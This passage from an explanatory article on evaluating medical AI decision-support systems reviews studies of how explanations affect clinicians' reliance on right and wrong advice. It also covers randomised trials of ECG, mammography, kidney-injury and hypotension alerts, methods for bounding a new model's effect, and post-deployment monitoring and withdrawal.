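| Shown with the prediction | Change when the advice was right | Change when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes the lead author giving the same figures for written reasons in the published study, about 13% and 21%. In the table, explanations that helped more with right advice also hurt more with wrong advice, as we would expect if explanations mainly made people more willing to follow the system.

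In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases. Their first choice was correct 11.5% of the time without advice, and advice raised this by 21.5 points. Wrong advice made almost no difference to their accuracy. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians did best with the prediction alone. Written reasons gave the smallest gain, 8.1 points less than the prediction alone, though that difference could be due to chance. But physicians who saw the reasons were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong.

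### Experiments in which explanations helped

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma using AI advice with and without explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.9% without explanations and 82.7% with them. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

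Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave each of 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, with a short description and at least one scan per case. One group worked without help, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help |
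|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. But asking for step-by-step reasons also changed the diagnoses, so better advice may explain some of the benefit. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right in that format and 15 with the plain diagnosis, a difference of 5 percentage points. If every radiologist simply followed the advice, that difference would account for 5 of the 7.2 points that separate the two groups. The advantage over the plain diagnosis also fell short of the usual standard of significance once the researchers adjusted for the radiologists'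 experience and background. The study is encouraging about step-by-step reasons, but a cleaner test would attach different explanations to the same diagnosis.

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) had 121 clinicians diagnose sore throats from smartphone photographs. The clinicians were more accurate with an AI system and one of three kinds of supporting information than with a standard checklist. However, the AI system was right in every case, and no group saw its predictions alone. We therefore can't tell from this result what the supporting information added or what would have happened if the system had been wrong.

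Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Similar cases, and explanations built on concepts that clinicians use, were associated with better decisions in several studies. Attributions and heat maps more often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, and their effects on decisions were less clear. The reviewers call the evidence methodologically fragile.

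### What separates the successes from the failures

**Expertise.** Lay people lost accuracy when the skin system was wrong, while physicians did not. The two groups had different tasks, so Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the system more than the physicians did. This supports the idea that doctors test an explanation against what they already know. But the physicians' own first diagnosis was right only about one time in nine, so there were few correct diagnoses for wrong advice to change. In the earlier mammogram experiment, where radiologists were right far more often on their own, wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced.

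Understanding machine learning does not replace medical knowledge. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. The familiar group chose worse drugs on average, presumably because they rejected good advice along with bad.

An explanation has to let people use something they would otherwise have missed. One that names a finding does this for readers who can look for the finding and know what it means, such as a radiologist told that a scan shows masses in the liver. In the skin study, the system mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the written explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves didn't match. A lay person can see the mismatch but can't judge whether it is enough to suggest cancer. The list of influential facts in the sepsis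 study had a different weakness, because a doctor can confirm the patient's heart rate but not that it deserved the weight the system gave it.

**Order of advice.** Xu and colleagues asked some participants for a diagnosis before showing them the system's advice and showed others the advice from the start. They classed participants as deferential if they were never right when the system was wrong. Among physicians who saw written reasons, showing the advice first raised the deferential share by 19 percentage points. Among lay people, the average rise was 8.4 points and could be due to chance. Each participant saw only two or three cases with wrong advice, so anyone who would have got those cases wrong without the advice also counts as deferential.

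Final accuracy was about the same in either order. The published abstract, in Stanford University's *All Publications*, says only that showing the diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". In the GPT-4 trial described earlier, physicians who saw the model's analysis first did slightly better in the end. Asking for the user's own view first is worthwhile where an independent opinion matters, but the evidence that it improves final decisions is weak.

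**How often the model is wrong.** If advice is right in a share $p$ of cases, adds $g$ points of accuracy when right and costs $l$ points when wrong, the average effect is

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,l$$

For lay people in the skin study, $p$ was 10/12. Written reasons therefore gained 13.4 × 0.83 − 21.1 × 0.17, or about 7.7 points, and the prediction alone gained about 4.7. Written reasons look better on this measure, which counts every mistake equally. But if a mistake caused by wrong advice does $k$ times as much harm as a mistake that right advice prevents, written reasons become the worse choice once $k$ is above about 3.7. That could happen if the system's typical error were to call a melanoma harmless. With a less accurate system, written reasons would become the worse choice at a lower value of $k$.

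### A test before adoption

A developer or hospital can test an explanation on past cases before anyone uses it on patients:

1. **Recruit the intended users.** Plan separate results for new and experienced staff, since the same explanation may help one group and mislead the other.
2. **Include wrong advice.** Take most of it from the model's real errors, and add some from a deliberately flawed version, as Jabbour and colleagues did. In the studies above that included wrong advice, its share ran from about a sixth to a third.
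3. **Assign people at random to four groups.** One works without advice, one sees the prediction alone, one sees the prediction with the explanation, and one sees it with an empty explanation of similar length. Give the last three groups identical predictions.
4. **Ask half of each group with advice for a decision before they see it.** Their first answers make it possible to measure over-reliance. The other half should see the advice when they would see it at work.
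5. **Record decisions and time taken, as well as confidence and trust.** Report the results separately for right and wrong advice.
6. **Weight the results** by how often the model is wrong in practice and how much harm each kind of error does.

The test includes an empty explanation because people may respond to the mere presence of an explanation. For example, randomly highlighted words helped people spot fake hotel reviews.

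Asking users how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. In the sepsis study, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how closely they followed the advice. The clinicians who diagnosed sore throats agreed with the AI system more often than with the checklist, yet they reported trusting it less and ordered more tests to confirm its answers. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence, which would be a benefit only if both rose more when the advice was right than when it was wrong.

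The same distinction applies to decisions. Model A from the earlier section raises 80 true alerts and 120 false ones. Suppose nurses who see only the score act on 80% of the true alerts and 50% of the false ones, and an explanation raises these shares to 90% and 60%. They now catch 8 more emergencies and make 12 more needless checks. If catching one emergency is worth nine needless checks, the gain is equivalent to 8 − 12/9, or 6.7 emergencies. However, the explanation has only made the nurses act more often and hasn't helped them tell true alerts from false ones. A rule to check every alert would catch 16 more emergencies than with the score alone and add 60 needless checks, a gain of 9.3. An explanation is worth adding when it widens the gap between the two shares, for example by raising the response to true alerts while leaving the response to false ones unchanged.

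The number of cases with wrong advice usually limits what such a test can detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of $\delta$ in a share near $q$, each group needs roughly

$$\frac{16\,q\,(1-q)}{\delta^2}$$

decisions. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of wrong advice that nurses reject takes about 400 decisions on wrong advice in each group. If every nurse sees 12 cases and the advice is wrong in two of them, that means 200 nurses per group. With wrong advice in four of the 12, it means 100. The true requirement is higher, because decisions by the same nurse tend to resemble each other. Few hospitals can recruit so many people, so a buyer should ask the vendor for the results of such a test, including the results for wrong advice on their own.

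## Testing the whole system in use

Each test so far covers one part of a decision-support system. Chart reviews check the label, net benefit helps check the threshold, and experiments on past cases check the explanation. A system can do well on all of them and still not help patients.

Model A flags 80 of the 100 ward patients who will have an emergency. If nurses would call a doctor in time for 50 of those 80 without the alert and for 70 with it, the alert adds 20 timely calls. If one timely call in four prevents serious harm, those 20 calls protect 5 patients. But the nurses also spend 20 hours on the 120 false alerts, at ten minutes each. Some of their other patients may come to harm in that time, which none of the separate tests measures.

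Comparing outcomes with and without the system is the only direct measure of the whole mismatch, because it includes all of these effects and any fault that nobody thought to look for. The outcome must matter to patients and differ from the training label. If a trial of the ward alert counted transfers to intensive care, the alert could change the result just by prompting more transfers. A trial doesn't show which part of a failed system was at fault, so developers still need the separate tests.

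### Ways to make the comparison

In silent running, the model scores current patients but nobody sees the scores. This shows whether the data arrive on time, how many alerts staff would get, and how well the model predicts outcomes under the hospital's usual care. It can't show whether anyone would act on the alerts or whether acting would help.

A before-and-after study compares outcomes in the months before and after the system goes live. It is cheap, but Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, warn that other events at the same time may strongly confound the comparison. For example, the hospital may have hired more nurses that year.

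Studies of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, suggest that the method of testing matters. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, 7 of 10 non-randomised studies found that patients did better with alerts, but three randomised trials found less benefit and some signs of harm.

An alert can also change which patients are included in the comparison. Suppose 1,000 patients have kidney injury and doctors record it in 630 of them, of whom 63 (10%) die. An alert then prompts doctors to record it in 70 more patients with milder injury, one of whom dies. The death rate among recorded cases falls to 64 of 700, or 9.1%, although the alert hasn't prevented any deaths.

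Assigning patients at random to care with or without the system removes both problems if the researchers use the same definition for each group. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) did this with 6,030 patients at six US hospitals. When a clinician opened a qualifying patient's record, the software enrolled the patient and chose a group. It logged a silent alert for each patient in the control group, so the researchers could see who would have received an alert.

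The same staff treat both groups in this design, which can bias the comparison. They may learn from the alerts to recognise kidney injury in control patients too, which would make the system look less effective than it is. Wilson and colleagues enrolled 20% more patients for this reason, but note that a larger trial doesn't remove the bias. The system could also look better than it is, because if the time staff lose to false alerts harms both groups equally, the comparison will miss that harm.

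Randomising whole wards or clinicians avoids most of this mixing and includes the effect on workload. The cost is a larger trial, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. With $n$ patients in wards of $m$ patients each, the trial has about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent patients, where $\rho$ measures how alike patients on the same ward are. With 20 wards of 150 patients and $\rho = 0.01$, a trial of 3,000 patients is worth one of about 1,200. A common variant, the stepped-wedge trial, starts every ward without the system and introduces it to them in random order. Every ward gets the system eventually, but the analysis has to separate its effect from changes over time.

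*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* is the protocol for a cluster-randomised trial of a system much like the ward alert. The model uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping that suggest they are watching a patient more closely than usual. The planned outcomes include deaths, cardiac arrests and unexpected transfers to intensive care. Deaths are the easiest of these to interpret, since a good warning system might increase transfers.

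### Four trials with different results

Trials with such outcomes are recent. Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* (April 2024) counted 88 published randomised trials of medical AI. Most measured intermediate results, such as finding a polyp, and none had death as its main outcome. The four trials below measured outcomes closer to what patients care about.

| System | What it predicts or detects | Main outcome of the trial | With the system | Without it | What staff saw |
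|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG alert | Death | Death within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% | A report and a warning |
| Mammogram reading | Breast cancer on the image | Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 | Marks on suspicious areas |
| Kidney injury alert | A rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood (a fixed rule, with no training) | Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% | A notice and a link to suggested tests |
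| Blood pressure index | Low blood pressure within minutes | Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days of surgery | 6.1% | 7.0% | An index, and readings that help identify the cause |

None of the trials compared versions of a system with and without an explanation, so they can't show whether explanations affected the results.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan, treated by 39 physicians. The physicians received a warning when the ECG model put a patient's risk above that of 95% of the general population, as it did for about 10% of the patients. With the alerts, the death rate was 17% lower in relative terms, although plausible values ranged from 1% to 30%.

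The model also scored the control patients, so the researchers could compare high-risk patients in both groups, and they found that these patients received most of the benefit. High-risk patients with alerts received more intensive care. The model predicts risk, not the benefit of treatment, so it could easily have failed in the way the earlier sections describe. Closer attention may help many patients with a dangerous ECG, but Lin and colleagues say it is not yet clear how the alert reduced deaths. Several of the researchers may profit from sales of the system outside Taiwan's military hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, found no other randomised trial with a fall in deaths as its main result, so a second trial would be valuable.

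Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammogram screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but in the AI group a risk score determined whether one or two would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this cut the reading work by 44%.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 with AI and 93 without. The researchers aimed to show that the AI group's rate was no more than 20% higher, and they succeeded, since the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. That range also includes no difference, so the university's headline, "Fewer missed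 cancer cases", is stronger than the evidence.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but this measure needs care. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, so sensitivity with AI was

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.55} \approx 80.5\%$$

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would have found some of the rest, when they might have been harder to treat. Some might never have caused harm, and finding those, which is called overdiagnosis, raises sensitivity without helping anyone. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. It is good evidence that radiologists can do much less reading without missing many more cancers.

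**Kidney injury.** The kidney alert had no training objective, and apart from a few laboratory errors every alert was correct by definition. But patients with alerts did no better overall than those without. Clinicians noticed the alerts, and they ordered fluids for 38.4% of patients with alerts and 34.8% of the others. They also recorded the diagnosis more often when there was an alert. However, the alert gave no advice about the particular patient, and doctors have no proven general treatment for kidney injury.

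At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of those without. Wilson and colleagues checked whether extra fluids, the number of other alerts or the type of clinician explained the deaths, but found no explanation. They had planned to compare hospitals but not to group them by teaching status, so they treat the finding as a hypothesis. The difference could be due to chance, but probably not to an unusually healthy control group, because the death rate at these hospitals was also 8.6% two years before the trial. The researchers had enrolled patients without asking for consent because an alert seemed to carry minimal risk.

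*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury, but also with more dialysis and no reduction in deaths.

**Blood pressure during surgery.** The Hypotension Prediction Index warns anaesthetists that average arterial pressure is about to fall below 65 mmHg. Retrospective studies had linked such falls to kidney and heart damage, as *Hypotension Prediction Index and Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension* explains. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) tested the index on 917 patients at 28 hospitals. When the index passed 80, anaesthetists followed a protocol that used further readings to identify the likely cause and choose fluids or drugs.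 Of the four systems, this one gave users the most help in understanding a warning.

Anaesthetists with the index gave more patients drugs to raise blood pressure (89% against 77%), but the difference in kidney injury could easily be due to chance. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of kidney injury, so it may have missed a smaller benefit. It did not record blood pressure during the operations, but smaller studies did. In a pilot trial of 150 lung operations by Habicher and colleagues, which *Year in Review 2025* summarises, the index led to fewer and shorter falls in pressure but no reduction in kidney injury. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* found less low pressure but more time with high pressure, probably because of overtreatment. Low pressure may be a poor proxy for the damage that anaesthetists want to prevent, or the treatment may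 itself do some harm.

### Information about benefit and better care

A system can show doctors which patients would benefit from treatment without improving anyone's care. *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Zhang, Phillips and van der Laan, 2026) gives these two properties separate names and formulas.

Let $V$ be what the doctor already knows and $R$ the new test result or model score. A test has explanatory effectiveness if $R$ changes the estimated treatment effect $\tau$:

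$$E\big[\{\tau(V,R) - \tau(V)\}^2\big] > 0$$

Pragmatic effectiveness is the improvement in the average outcome, $\theta$, when the rule for choosing treatment can use the result:

$$\theta(d_{V,R}) - \theta(d_V)$$

Here $d_V$ is a treatment rule based only on what the doctor knew before the result, and $d_{V,R}$ is one that also uses the result. Suppose half of all patients test positive, and doctors are considering one of two treatments. The table gives each treatment's effect on survival in percentage points.

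| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect if the test is positive | +10 | +10 |
| Effect if the test is negative | +2 | −2 |
| Best policy without the test | Treat everyone (+6) | Treat everyone (+4) |
| Best policy with the test | Treat everyone (+6) | Treat only positives (+5) |
| Pragmatic effectiveness | 0 | 1 |

For treatment 1, the test correctly identifies who gains most, but everybody should have the treatment anyway. For treatment 2, the test spares half the patients a harmful treatment. All of the benefit of testing comes from patients whose treatment changes.

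The main version of the formula compares the best possible rules. Its value can't be negative, because an ideal doctor could ignore an unhelpful result. Real doctors may not do that, and the kidney alert may have made some patients worse off. The value is therefore best read as the most a test could contribute. It can show before a trial that a system has nothing to offer, but a positive value doesn't show that staff will achieve the gain. Zhang, Phillips and van der Laan illustrate the method only with simulations and a synthetic dataset on colorectal cancer. Applying it to data from ordinary care also requires the assumptions about unrecorded causes and overlap described earlier.

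### What an old trial can show about a new model

Even a good trial tests only one version of a model. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the share did not improve (44.5%, against 45.0% before).

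Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, offer a way to estimate a new model's effect from a trial of an older one. The researchers run the new model on the patients in the old trial and see where its predictions agree with the old ones. They then calculate the lowest and highest average outcome that the new model could have produced, given these assumptions:

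- **Correct predictions do no harm.** For any patient, a correct prediction leads to an outcome at least as good as a wrong one.
- **Users trust better models more.** If two models make the same prediction, users follow the one that is more accurate for that kind of patient at least as closely. This leads to equal or better outcomes when the prediction is right, and equal or worse ones when it is wrong.
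- **A neutral output changes nothing.** If the model raises no alert, staff act as they would without a model. The method also works without this assumption, but its range may be wider.
- **Outcomes have known limits,** such as 0 for death and 1 for survival.

The method also requires the correct answer for every patient, and the prediction must not affect that answer. It therefore suits a diagnosis that doctors can confirm later, but not the ward alert, because a nurse who responds may prevent the emergency that the model predicted.

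Suppose an old trial compared using a pneumonia alert with using none, and 1,000 of its patients fall into four groups. A new model is more accurate than the old one for every kind of patient.

| New model | Old model | Patients | Survival in the old trial | Possible survival with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | No alert | 600 | 95% | 95% |
| Correct alert | Correct alert | 200 | 90% | 90% to 100% |
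| Correct alert | No alert | 150 | 80% | 80% to 100% |
| False alert | No alert | 50 | 95% | 0% to 95% |
| All patients | | 1,000 | 91.8% | 87.0% to 96.8% |

The new model corrects 150 mistakes and makes 50 new ones. Its survival rate could be higher or lower than the old model's 91.8%, so a cautious hospital would want more evidence. The lowest possible rate assumes that all 50 patients with new false alerts die, which is very unlikely, but the old trial didn't show how staff would respond to such alerts.

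Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on a trial of risk scores for bail decisions, with outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. For a retrained model, the method gave a range of 0.62 to 0.74, and the true value was 0.73. An earlier method gave a range three times as wide. When the new model raised alerts for 80% of defendants instead of 28%, the range widened to 0.43 to 0.76. The method can also use records from before any model was in use by treating them as a trial with only a control group.

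Trial data can disprove some of the method's assumptions. For example, if two models disagree and patients do better with the one that was wrong, the assumption that correct predictions never do harm must be false. The kidney alerts may be such a case, since correct alerts were associated with more deaths at two hospitals. Passing this check doesn't prove the assumption. The simulated judges behaved largely as the method assumes.

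### Whether trials are too slow

Developers may reasonably object that a trial takes years while models change every month, so the result will apply to a product that no longer exists. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, a trial needs about 12,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 4.3% to 3.6%. Enrolling both groups at the kidney trial's rate of about 290 patients a month would take seven years, and no hospital can run a new trial of that size for every update.

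But a hospital can keep a tested version until a new one offers enough improvement to justify another test. It will miss some real improvements, though the two mammography versions show that a version that scores better on past cases may not be better where patients need it to be.

Trials can also be faster and cheaper now. Wilson and colleagues built enrolment and randomisation into the record software, and suggest that later trials could do the same. An alert that covers all inpatients would enrol far more people each month than one for kidney injury. A hospital group could also keep a small, randomly chosen share of patients or wards without alerts, so that it always has a comparison for the current version. But if the evidence of benefit becomes strong, leaving those patients out will be hard to justify. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues mention another design, by Nercessian and others, that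 adapts a running trial to new models by assuming that patients have the same outcomes whenever the models' predictions agree.

Some results also apply to more than one version of a model. If a trial shows that calling a doctor helps patients with certain signs, that result also applies to a new model that flags the same patients. For an update that changes few alerts, it may therefore be enough to run the new version silently for a period and calculate bounds. An update that flags many new patients, or changes what staff see, needs a new trial.

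### Monitoring and withdrawal

A successful trial doesn't guarantee that a system will keep working after staff, patients and software have changed. The hospital needs to record what people do and what happens to patients as well as monitoring the AUC, which can stay level or rise while patients do worse. It also needs to decide before launch what would make it stop using the system.

| What to record | What would justify a pause or withdrawal |
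|---|---|
| Actions after alerts, and actions for similar patients whose alerts stayed silent | Staff act no sooner or more often with the alert than without it |
| Overrides, the reasons for them and what happened to those patients | Staff often dismiss alerts for patients who then come to harm, and retraining or redesign doesn't help |
| Deaths and other serious outcomes, by hospital and patient group | Harm in any group passes a limit set in advance |
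| Missing data, number of alerts and software version | A change that nobody has tested (return to silent running until someone has) |

In the first case the alert may be doing no direct harm, but it costs time and has stopped giving anything in return.

The kidney trial shows why each hospital's outcomes should be examined separately. The safety board's guidelines for stopping the trial at an interim analysis sensibly required less evidence for harm (a p-value of 0.005 or less) than for benefit (0.001 or less). But the board's analyses combined all six hospitals, and the overall death rate was 8.9% in both groups. By the end of the trial, the p-value for the difference in death rates between the groups at the two non-teaching hospitals was 0.003.

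Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a hospital checks 20 independent groups and counts any p-value below 0.05 as harm, it has a 64% chance of at least one alarm even if the system is harmless ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). With a limit of 0.005, the chance is about 10%. A reasonable policy is to pause the system for a group when its result crosses a looser limit, investigate, and withdraw the system if the harm appears again in new data or someone finds the cause. Small groups may never produce a clear statistical signal, so staff also need a way to report individual cases.

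Withdrawing the system also has risks if staff have come to depend on it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors began routinely using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so another change may explain the drop. A hospital can still guard against dependence by having staff regularly work some cases without the system and recording their results.
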